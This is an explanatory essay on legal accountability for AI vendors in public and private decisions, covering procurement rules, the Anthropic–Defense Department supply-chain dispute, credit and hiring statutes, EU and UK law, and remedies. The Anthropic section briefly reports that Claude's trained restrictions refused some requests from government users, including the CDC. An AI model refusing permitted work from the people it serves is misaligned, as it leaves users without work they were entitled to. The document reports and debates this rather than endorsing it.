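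M-25-22, which covers purchasing, tells agencies to secure the right to test and monitor what they buy, to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, and to avoid dependence on one supplier. Vendors may not train commercial models on the government's non-public data without its consent. Neither memo requires vendors to waive secrecy when someone appeals. The budget office added its rules on ideological neutrality in December 2025.

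The memos bind agencies, and they bind a vendor only if an agency writes their requirements into the contract. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, federal purchasing law makes that difficult. Agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Part 12 covers commercial products and is based on the idea that the government should buy them much as any other customer would. An agency can ask for training data or audit logs, but a vendor that does not give these to other customers can refuse.

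The article's example is SweetREX, a tool created by an undergraduate and powered mainly by Google's Gemini. The Department of Housing and Urban Development used it to review more than a thousand sections of its regulations, and staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations. An agency must be able to explain why it changes a rule, and it must not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. It cannot easily rule out such factors if it doesn't know how the model learned to make recommendations. The article proposes using Part 15, a slower process in which the agency negotiates terms.

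The problem is real, but Part 12 is less rigid than this implies. Agencies have long been able to combine Part 12 with Part 15's negotiation procedures, adapt commercial terms to their needs, and depart from normal commercial practice with a waiver. An agency could also accept bids only from companies that offer logs and test access. Getting a company to disclose its full training data would be much harder, and often less useful than getting permission to test the model on the agency's own cases.

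Tillipman puts more emphasis on bargaining power, writing that agencies could demand greater transparency but rarely do. The General Services Administration, the government's main civilian purchasing agency, has signed cheap government-wide deals with leading AI companies on standard commercial terms. Low prices encourage agencies to build their work around a product before they have negotiated safeguards, and an executive order directs them to buy commercial products wherever practicable.

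In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause that would bind contractors directly, according to Notice & Comment. The clause covers control of data, the ability to switch suppliers, domestic sourcing and ideological neutrality. Technology companies objected that it was vague and threatened their intellectual property.

### How cities buy AI

Cities have even less bargaining power. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology departments, and others handled purchasing or vendors. The researchers checked these accounts against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where these were available.

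Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they had to buy it. Their purchasing rules were decades old and applied to AI much as they did to pencils and school buses. Those rules often exempt purchases below a certain price from full review. Staff could therefore adopt free or very cheap AI tools without the checks required for expensive ones, even though price is a poor guide to potential harm. A free chatbot that a caseworker uses to summarise files could affect more people than a costly program for scheduling road repairs.

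Some cities had begun to add questions about AI to their reviews. But employees said that vendors knew far more about the products than the city did, that the city had too little leverage to demand more, and that it was unclear who should monitor a system after the purchase. Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Smaller places probably have fewer specialists and even less leverage. The team did not interview vendors, who might have explained which requests they refuse and why.

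Cities could partly solve the leverage problem by acting together. The Government AI Coalition, which local governments formed during the interview period, publishes standard documents for buying AI. A questionnaire used by hundreds of public bodies is harder for a vendor to ignore than one from a single city. Cities could also base review on what a tool will do, so that a free product that influences benefits decisions gets the same scrutiny as an expensive one.

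### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clauses so far restrict the vendor, but Anthropic used its Defense Department contracts for Claude to restrict the government, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, weeks before his ultimatum to the company, Secretary Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for buying AI allow "any lawful use".

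Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so serious. Its chief executive accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

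The department held that the government decides which lawful uses it needs. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that the military must have full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems (Fox News). One practical argument for this is that soldiers need to know that a tool will work, and cannot stop during an operation to argue about a supplier's terms. The government also answers to voters and courts in a way that Anthropic does not.

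Hegseth could have simply bought elsewhere, but chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The statute before the D.C. Circuit defines that as the risk that someone will sabotage a system, or otherwise manipulate its design or operation, in order to disrupt it, spy through it or deny its use. The two courts read the facts very differently:

| | California court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
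|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It has no access to Claude once the model is running in a national security system, and its usage policy is only a promise in a contract | It trains restrictions into Claude, which have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked |
| Was there good reason to fear that it would? | No; the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo | Yes; a dispute over whether the terms covered a current overseas operation left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed |
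| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No; it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes; it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |
| Result | The court cancelled the designation and the wider ban on dealing with the company | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The courts' technical findings are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the department is already running, but it trains the next version. In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that his colleague Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the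 hearing in May. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

Both courts had evidence for their positions. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so the concern about refusals had a basis. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits, a threat that is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

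The statute's wording is also open to argument. "Sabotage" suggests a hidden, hostile act, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. But the D.C. Circuit could rely on the statute's broader words about manipulating a product's design to deny its use.

For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote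 on 20 November. The government's appeal against an earlier order in the California case was still open in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Who should set the limits

Neither outcome would give Americans a dependable limit on AI surveillance. If Anthropic wins, its terms restrict only its own product, and the department can buy from a competitor without such terms. Anthropic could also change its mind, and it can do little to check whether the department keeps its promise, because it cannot see how the department uses Claude. If the department wins, the limit is existing law as the department's own lawyers read it.

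Goodwin and Salem object that this leaves the decision to a Cabinet secretary and company executives. They want Congress to prohibit contractors from supplying AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or to require the department to certify that it does not use AI for either purpose. Congress has restricted purchases before. Section 889 of a 2019 defence law limited the government's dealings with certain Chinese companies, and agencies then wrote the detailed rules. Goodwin and Salem would also rely on career civil servants to warn lawmakers about new risks and, in the longer term, have the government build its own models.

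A statute would bind every vendor and remain in force under a new secretary. But Congress moves slowly, much military work is secret, and a definition written for this year's models could forbid harmless uses or fail to cover new ones.

The two limits in this dispute also call for different answers. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose a target is partly a technical question, and the developer knows more than anyone about where its model fails. Any careful manufacturer would refuse to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe, and better test results could remove the objection. Surveillance could threaten people's rights even if the model worked perfectly, so elected lawmakers should set that limit in public. Until they do, it is reasonable for a company to decline the work and for an agency to find another supplier.

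The same reasoning applies to the clauses that protect people like Dobbs. A vendor can say what its software is able to log or explain, and an agency can decide which cases need the most review. But the right to see the evidence in an appeal should not depend on how well a city's purchasing officer negotiates. A state legislature could require a clause guaranteeing that right in every contract for software that decides benefits, as Idaho's did for pretrial tools. All vendors would then bid on the same terms, and a small city would not need bargaining power to get the clause.

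## Duties set by statute on private deciders

A legislature can require every company that makes a certain kind of decision to give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal, even if the company has never had a government contract. American lenders have worked under such rules since the 1970s.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must normally notify her within 30 days, and must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation under the Act requires the lender to name what counted against her, such as a short time in her job. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders that cannot explain their own models are not exempt.

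The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information the decider gets from outside sources. A "consumer report" is, roughly, information about a person's credit, character or way of life that a company supplies to help others decide on credit, insurance, housing or a job. Anyone who refuses a person because of such a report must name the company that supplied it and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Employers must show her the report before they act on it.

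People can use these rights to correct errors. In a study released in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a fifth of them got a report changed by disputing it, and for about 5% the change was big enough that they might pay less for a loan. People without expert help are probably less successful.

Job applicants would gain a lot if an AI hiring score counted as a consumer report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 supporting that view for some scores, but withdrew it in 2025. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5. They allege that the company compiles reports on people who never get to see them. Eightfold replied that it uses only data that candidates share or customers provide.

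The case could depend on where the data came from, because the Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information to supply reports, and a software supplier may do neither. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple had trouble refinancing their home after Fannie Mae's software wrongly treated an earlier sale as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency, because it had supplied the software and the lenders had used it. A hiring vendor that only sorts an employer's own files can make the same argument, but this will be harder for a vendor that adds its own data about applicants.

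### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers that used its hiring software. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and got none of them. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Employers had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional function of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, which a spreadsheet or an email program does not perform. The reasoning resembles the public function test for state action, except that the function must be one that employers, rather than governments, traditionally perform.

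In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let proceed a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

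The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that each employer chose which features to switch on. Applicants also reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

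That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because almost every employer rejects most applicants. It would be better to compare how often each group of employers rejected people over 40, but Workday says the data from discovery do not include ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to sue one by one (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and few people could afford that over a lost job application.

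Even a complete win for Mobley would not give applicants a right to reasons. An applicant whose CV the software misread in a way unrelated to race, age or another protected trait would still have no claim.

### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that xAI then sued and that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. In May the state replaced the law before it took effect. The new version drops the impact assessments and focuses on disclosure and individual rights.

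Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, and California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions both apply from 1 January 2027 and cover jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. The comparison below draws on the bill's text and on Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations? | Anyone doing business in the state, including small firms and non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their income from selling or sharing data |
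| How much must the AI matter? | Its output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome | It must replace human judgment |
| Are public benefits covered? | Yes | No |
| What must people hear beforehand? | That the company uses such a system; a public notice is enough | How the system works and how to opt out |
| What can they get afterwards? | An account of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; correction of wrong data; human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | The output and how the business used it; a human appeal if the business offers no opt-out, with exceptions |

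A California company can avoid the rules by putting a person in charge of the decision, but only if that person understands the output, analyses it alongside other information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's equally demanding definition of human review requires the reviewer to look at the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". On paper, this excludes rubber-stamping, which might show up in a benefits office's override logs.

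Colorado's exemptions matter more for the people in the earlier examples. The Act covers decisions about public benefits. A state agency may not be a "person doing business in Colorado", but a company running the agency's system could be. However, the Act exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The vendor whose model flagged Maria Ruiz's food assistance would argue that this exemption covers everything it does. Her lawyer could reply that stopping her benefits is an eligibility decision, whatever prompted it. The Act also largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law and the firms that process data for them. State Medicaid programmes are subject to that law, so a formula like the one that cut Tammy Dobbs's care would probably be exempt.

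The Act requires a company to describe the decision and the part the system played in it, but does not expressly require the company to give its reasons. A company might try to comply by writing that it refused an application and that a score contributed. The attorney general can require more in the detailed rules, which he must adopt by the start date.

### Cost and vagueness

Business groups have opposed those rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state has published no estimate of the rules' cost and will finish them only shortly before companies must comply. He asks for at least a year's delay or a grace period. Both complaints are fair, but the cost of explaining decisions is unlikely to be prohibitive. Lenders have given specific reasons for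 their decisions over the past half century, and Florida estimated that rewriting its Medicaid notices would cost about 31 cents a person.

Some of his other objections concern what companies would have to reveal:

- **Sources of data.** The draft requires companies to name each source, and the Chamber would rather give categories such as "public records". A category would be little use to Ruiz. She could disprove the second job only because her letter named Lakeside Warehouse.
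- **Scores.** The Chamber fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score tells a competitor very little, and lenders already have to disclose credit scores they relied on. For fraud models the worry is more serious, because a criminal could send in many false claims and compare the results.
- **Influence.** The draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if the official saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this also catches reviewers who agreed with the system for their own reasons. But a company can rebut the presumption by showing independent review, and it holds the records, while the applicant has none.

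Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues against special liability rules for AI. Someone who loses a job because of his race suffers the same harm whether a supervisor or an algorithm was biased, so Lyons thinks the ordinary law should cover both. He argues that special rules discourage companies from using AI even where it would be fairer than people, and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. He prefers laws like Utah's, under which companies that break consumer law cannot use the AI as a defense. A similar rule for Connecticut employers accused of discrimination took effect in October 2026, and Colorado's new Act contains one too.

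Lyons wrote about Colorado's original law, and his argument is strongest against its broad duty to prevent discrimination. It is weaker against a duty to give notice, because ordinary law cannot help people who do not know they might have a claim. Claims Journal reports that experts attribute the small number of lawsuits over hiring software partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used it.

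### Laws that nobody enforces

New York City has the longest record with a law of this kind. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while his auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

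Colorado could repeat this experience. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's lawsuit against the old law had also left enforcement suspended as of October.

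Congress could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Colorado could answer that its Act regulates how companies use AI, although the documents it requires from developers come closer to regulating development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care.

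The Trump administration has tried to act against state AI laws without Congress. Its July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). But the President cannot cancel a state statute by himself. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, points out that only an existing federal law can displace state law, so states may regulate until Congress acts.

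### When a score is the decision in Europe

European law starts from a broader rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits when companies and governments may make decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. The company must also provide safeguards, usually including human review.

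In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. It said that the weighting was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. Without the ruling, she would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

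The court closed the same accountability gap that Crawford and Schultz found in American benefits cases, and did so without asking whether SCHUFA resembled a government. But the ruling still depends on evidence about how lenders behave, so an agency whose customers give real weight to other information can argue that its score was only advice.

In February 2025 the same court explained how much such a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a vague summary would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help, and this is close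 to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and her colleagues had proposed.

A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is better than Colorado's rule, which lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer it has done so.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide public benefits, credit or jobs. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies providing public services, and organisations using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effects on people's rights before they use the system. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Both duties fall on the organisation using the system, so a vendor that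 only supplies it doesn't have to give the person an explanation under Article 86.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Article 27 now applies from the later date. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, still formally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so people will probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

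### Britain's test of public functions

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 also binds private bodies as public authorities if they have some "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. To decide whether a function is public, judges consider whether the body receives public money, exercises statutory powers, takes the place of government or provides a public service. Unlike the American public function test, the Act does not require that only government has traditionally done the job.

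The courts have read "public function" narrowly. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the council had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a care home run by a company, Southern Cross, and paid most of the fees. After a dispute with her family, the company told her to leave. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the company was not performing a public function. The majority reasoned that the council had a duty to arrange care, but that providing it was an ordinary business. The dissenting judges thought it mattered more that the state had taken responsibility for her and was paying.

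Parliament reversed the result in *YL* the following year, but only for care homes. The current version, in the Care Act 2014, applies the Human Rights Act to registered care providers when a local authority arranges or pays for the care, including personal care at home. People who arrange and pay for all their care themselves do not get this protection. Courts still look to *YL* for guidance on other outsourced services, such as software.

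### One vendor under both tests

Suppose the vendor of the food-assistance fraud model works in both countries, in three different roles.

| What the vendor does | US Constitution | Human Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an agency a list of suspicious claims | Probably a private actor | Probably a private actor |
| Decides claims, writes the notices and hears the first appeal | Arguably a state actor, because it carries out the state's own duty of fair procedure | Probably a public authority, because it uses the state's powers over people's entitlements |
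| Screens tenants for private landlords | A private actor | A private actor |

The British test helps claimants most in the middle row. Unlike an American claimant, a British claimant does not have to explain why her case can succeed even though private insurers also decide claims. She would, however, have to distinguish *YL* by stressing that this vendor decides who is entitled to help and does not merely provide it.

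Neither test covers the tenant-screening business, and statutes matter most there. If the vendor supplies reports on applicants, an American tenant can get a copy and dispute mistakes. In Germany, the vendor's score would count as the decision if landlords rely heavily on it. But a legislature can take these rights away more easily than it can amend a constitution. Colorado, for example, removed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before anyone had used it.

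Ruiz is in the opposite position. She has constitutional rights against the agency, but Colorado's fraud exemption might leave her with no statutory rights against the vendor. The state could fix this without helping fraudsters by exempting only the methods vendors use to detect fraud. The vendor would still have to tell her which wage record it had counted and give her a chance to show that the record was wrong.

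## Choosing whom to sue and what a court can order

If an agency wrongly stops Maria Ruiz's food assistance, she can appeal and ask a court to order the agency to follow fair procedure. Getting money from the vendor is harder, and the law she would use depends on which government the vendor served. The table assumes a court has already found the state or local vendor to be a state actor.

| | State or local vendor | Federal vendor | Purely private company |
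|---|---|---|---|
| **Damages** | Available under Section 1983 if the company's own policy caused a constitutional violation | No constitutional claim against the company; possibly a claim under state law | Only under a contract, a statute or ordinary tort law |
| **Injunction** | Against the company and the officials who run the programme | Usually against the agency; in principle against the company too | Only if a contract, statute or tort claim supports one |
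| **Disclosure** | Discovery from both sides; state records law for the agency's files | Freedom of Information Act; in a challenge to an agency decision, usually just the agency's file | Discovery, or a statutory right such as a copy of a credit report |

### Vendors that work for a state or city

Under Section 1983, an employer is not automatically liable for what its employees do. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city owes damages only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Federal appeals courts generally apply the same rule to private companies.

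That rule is easier to meet with software than with most kinds of work. If a vendor chose to treat silence as fraud and wrote that into its code, it has a policy that applies to everyone. A coding error is different because nobody chose it, though it starts to look like a policy if managers learn of it and leave it in place.

The *Monell* rule is hardest on claimants when several people each make a small mistake. In *Shields v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2014), a prisoner with a torn chest tendon missed the chance of effective surgery because a company's medical staff had divided responsibility for his care. He lost because he could not trace the delay to a company policy, although the appeals judges doubted that the rule should protect companies at all. A vendor could escape liability in the same way if one employee misread the specification and another ran too few tests.

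Vendors usually cannot rely on qualified immunity, which spares officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), Justice Breyer wrote for a narrow U.S. Supreme Court majority that guards employed by a private prison company did not have this immunity, because competition and insurance already gave the company reasons to avoid both timid and abusive guards. But in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court extended the immunity to a private lawyer hired by a city to help investigate a firefighter's sick leave. Joondeph's *Opinion analysis* reads *Filarsky* as creating a presumption of immunity for private actors.

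A software company with a long contract and little daily supervision looks more like the prison company, while a statistician an agency hires for a month to check its fraud model looks more like the lawyer.

Another reason to sue a state's vendor is that it may be the only defendant with enough money to compensate a large group in federal court. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot order a state to pay benefits it wrongly withheld. Cities do not have this protection, and contractors usually do not either.

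### Vendors that work for the federal government

Section 1983 does not cover actions taken under federal authority, so people suing over federal programmes have relied on *Bivens*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court itself allowed damages against federal officers. John Malesko tried to use it against a company that ran a halfway house for federal prisoners in New York. He had a heart attack while climbing the stairs to the fifth floor. He alleged that an employee had made him take the stairs even though he had a heart condition and permission to use the lift.

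In *Correctional Services Corporation v. Malesko* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Malesko could not sue the company under *Bivens*. The majority reasoned that *Bivens* exists to deter individual officers, and that claimants would stop suing individuals if they could sue a company. It added that he could have sued for negligence, and that an injunction is the proper way to change an organisation's policy.

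Suing the company's employees is not much easier. Richard Pollard, who hurt his elbows in a privately run federal prison, alleged that the staff gave him poor medical care. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), Justice Breyer wrote that he had to sue under state tort law, which offered roughly similar compensation and deterrence. Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Pollard would have had a federal remedy if the government had run the prison.

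Both rulings rest on the assumption that state law offers an alternative to a constitutional claim, which is reasonable for a prisoner with an injured arm but not for a person who loses benefits without a fair hearing. Justice Stevens warned in his *Malesko* dissent that due process violations may have no equivalent in state tort law. Justice Breyer's opinion in *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012) did not decide such cases, and the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case criticises the Court for giving little guidance on when a state remedy is inadequate.

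Other rulings make that opening very small. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had wrongly lost disability benefits sought damages for the hardship they suffered before the government restored the payments. The Court refused because Congress had already created an elaborate appeals system. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it told judges to leave new *Bivens* claims to Congress if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide.

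The claimant can still challenge the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A court can set aside a decision that is unlawful or arbitrary, but it cannot award damages. It usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons. Someone challenging a Medicare denial generally has to finish Medicare's own appeals before going to court.

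### Contractors that followed instructions

A federal vendor facing a claim under a statute or state law may argue that it did what the government told it to do. This defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a builder to improve navigation on the Missouri River, and the builder's dikes washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The builder was not liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the builder had stayed within the government's instructions.

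In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Court held that a contractor loses the defence if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had approved a recruiting campaign that would text only people who had agreed to receive the messages. José Gomez, who had not agreed, received one and sued the marketing company that ran the campaign.

In the earlier fraud example, the vendor set its model's cut-off score at 70, which stopped payments to 290 honest households. The vendor would have a good defence if a federal agency had lawfully ordered that cut-off, but a poor one if the agency had asked only for "high-risk claims" and the vendor had picked the number. If a statute required an official to decide each case, an order to automate the decisions would be invalid and would not protect the vendor.

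The latest ruling affects when contractors can appeal. GEO Group runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, where it made detainees clean common areas without pay. Those who refused faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO paid $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over both policies. GEO invoked *Yearsley*, but the trial judge found that its contract had not required it to adopt them.

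GEO appealed before trial. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that it could not do so, because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. The federal government had supported Menocal on this point. By the time the Court ruled, the appeal had taken more than three years in a case that began in 2014.

Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal Court* (2026) argues that the ruling matters mainly for timing and bargaining power. A contractor that loses the argument early must now go to trial or settle. Officials who claim qualified immunity can still appeal before trial, as Michigan officials did in the unemployment case.

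### What each order achieves

Suppose each of the 290 honest households in the fraud example lost $400 a month for three months. An order to stop using the model would protect people whose claims come up next, but it would not repay the $348,000 those households lost in total.

To help them, a court could order the agency to reopen all 500 stopped claims and decide them without the score, since nobody yet knows which ones were honest. At 90 minutes a file, that would take 750 hours. Sending new notices inviting people to appeal would take less time, but would miss anyone who had moved or given up.

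A federal court cannot order a state to pay the $348,000, but under *Quern v. Jordan* (1979) it can order the state to tell people how to claim back payments through the state's own procedures. Back payments do not cover harm that followed from the loss, such as an eviction, so a household needs a damages claim to seek compensation for that.

A change to the model is the hardest order for a judge to get right, because judges have no special skill in deciding how many frauds to let through in order to spare honest households. It is better to order the agency to measure its errors, justify its choice and report back, much as the judge in Idaho did with the care-budget tool.

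### When only the vendor can alter the software

An order against the agency may achieve little if its staff cannot change the code. Crawford and Schultz use this problem to argue for suing vendors directly. In federal court, an injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help the defendant break it, so a vendor that kept running a banned formula for the agency could be in contempt. But the court probably could not make a vendor that isn't a party to the case write a corrected version.

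An agency can demand a repair or end the contract, but these options work only if it has another way to make the decisions. Arkansas could have gone back to using nurses, who had set care hours before the state bought the formula. A state whose whole Medicaid programme runs on one company's system cannot replace it in a month, so the company can charge more for the repair.

A court can reduce the vendor's leverage by ordering a result instead of a repair to the formula. It might forbid the agency to cut anyone's care until a trained person has assessed them without the formula. The agency could comply the next day, at some expense, and would then have a strong reason to press the vendor for a repair or find another vendor. If the agency cannot afford those assessments, the claimant needs the vendor to be a party to the case.

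### Standing, causation and classes

Each claimant needs standing, and a mistake in someone's file may not be enough of an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses. By the same reasoning, if a fraud model flagged someone but their payments continued, they would probably recover nothing.

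Standing rules can also be a reason to sue the vendor. In *Fox v. Saginaw County, Michigan* (2023), a man with a claim against one county could not sue 26 others that had harmed other people in the same way. If ten states used the same faulty benefits software, a suit against their agencies would likewise need a claimant harmed by each one. A single claimant would have standing to sue the company that supplied all ten, though a judge might still find the states' programmes too different for a single class.

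Causation is harder to prove when an official accepted the vendor's advice. In the unemployment software case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan compared two earlier cases. In one, a probation department recommended that a judge send a man to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. The department was liable even though the judge made the decision, because judges naturally follow such advice. In the other, a contractor reported doctors who had broken the rules of a monitoring programme, and the state suspended their licences. The contractor was not liable because it only made the reports its contract required and had no influence over the suspensions.

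An AI vendor that recommends denying a claim is closer to the probation department, especially if its logs show that officials nearly always follow its recommendations. A vendor that only passes on a mismatch in wage records is closer to the contractor.

Class actions matter because most people will not sue alone over $1,200, but the Michigan claimants never got one. They have also become important for injunctions since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions broader than the claimants themselves need. The Court did not decide whether a judge may still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

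People who win a Section 1983 suit can usually recover their legal fees from the losing side. But under *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), they cannot recover fees if they have won only a preliminary injunction and the government then ends the dispute by changing its rules. An agency that switches off a faulty system before final judgment may therefore owe no fees, which makes similar cases harder to fund.

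### Treating the software as a defective product

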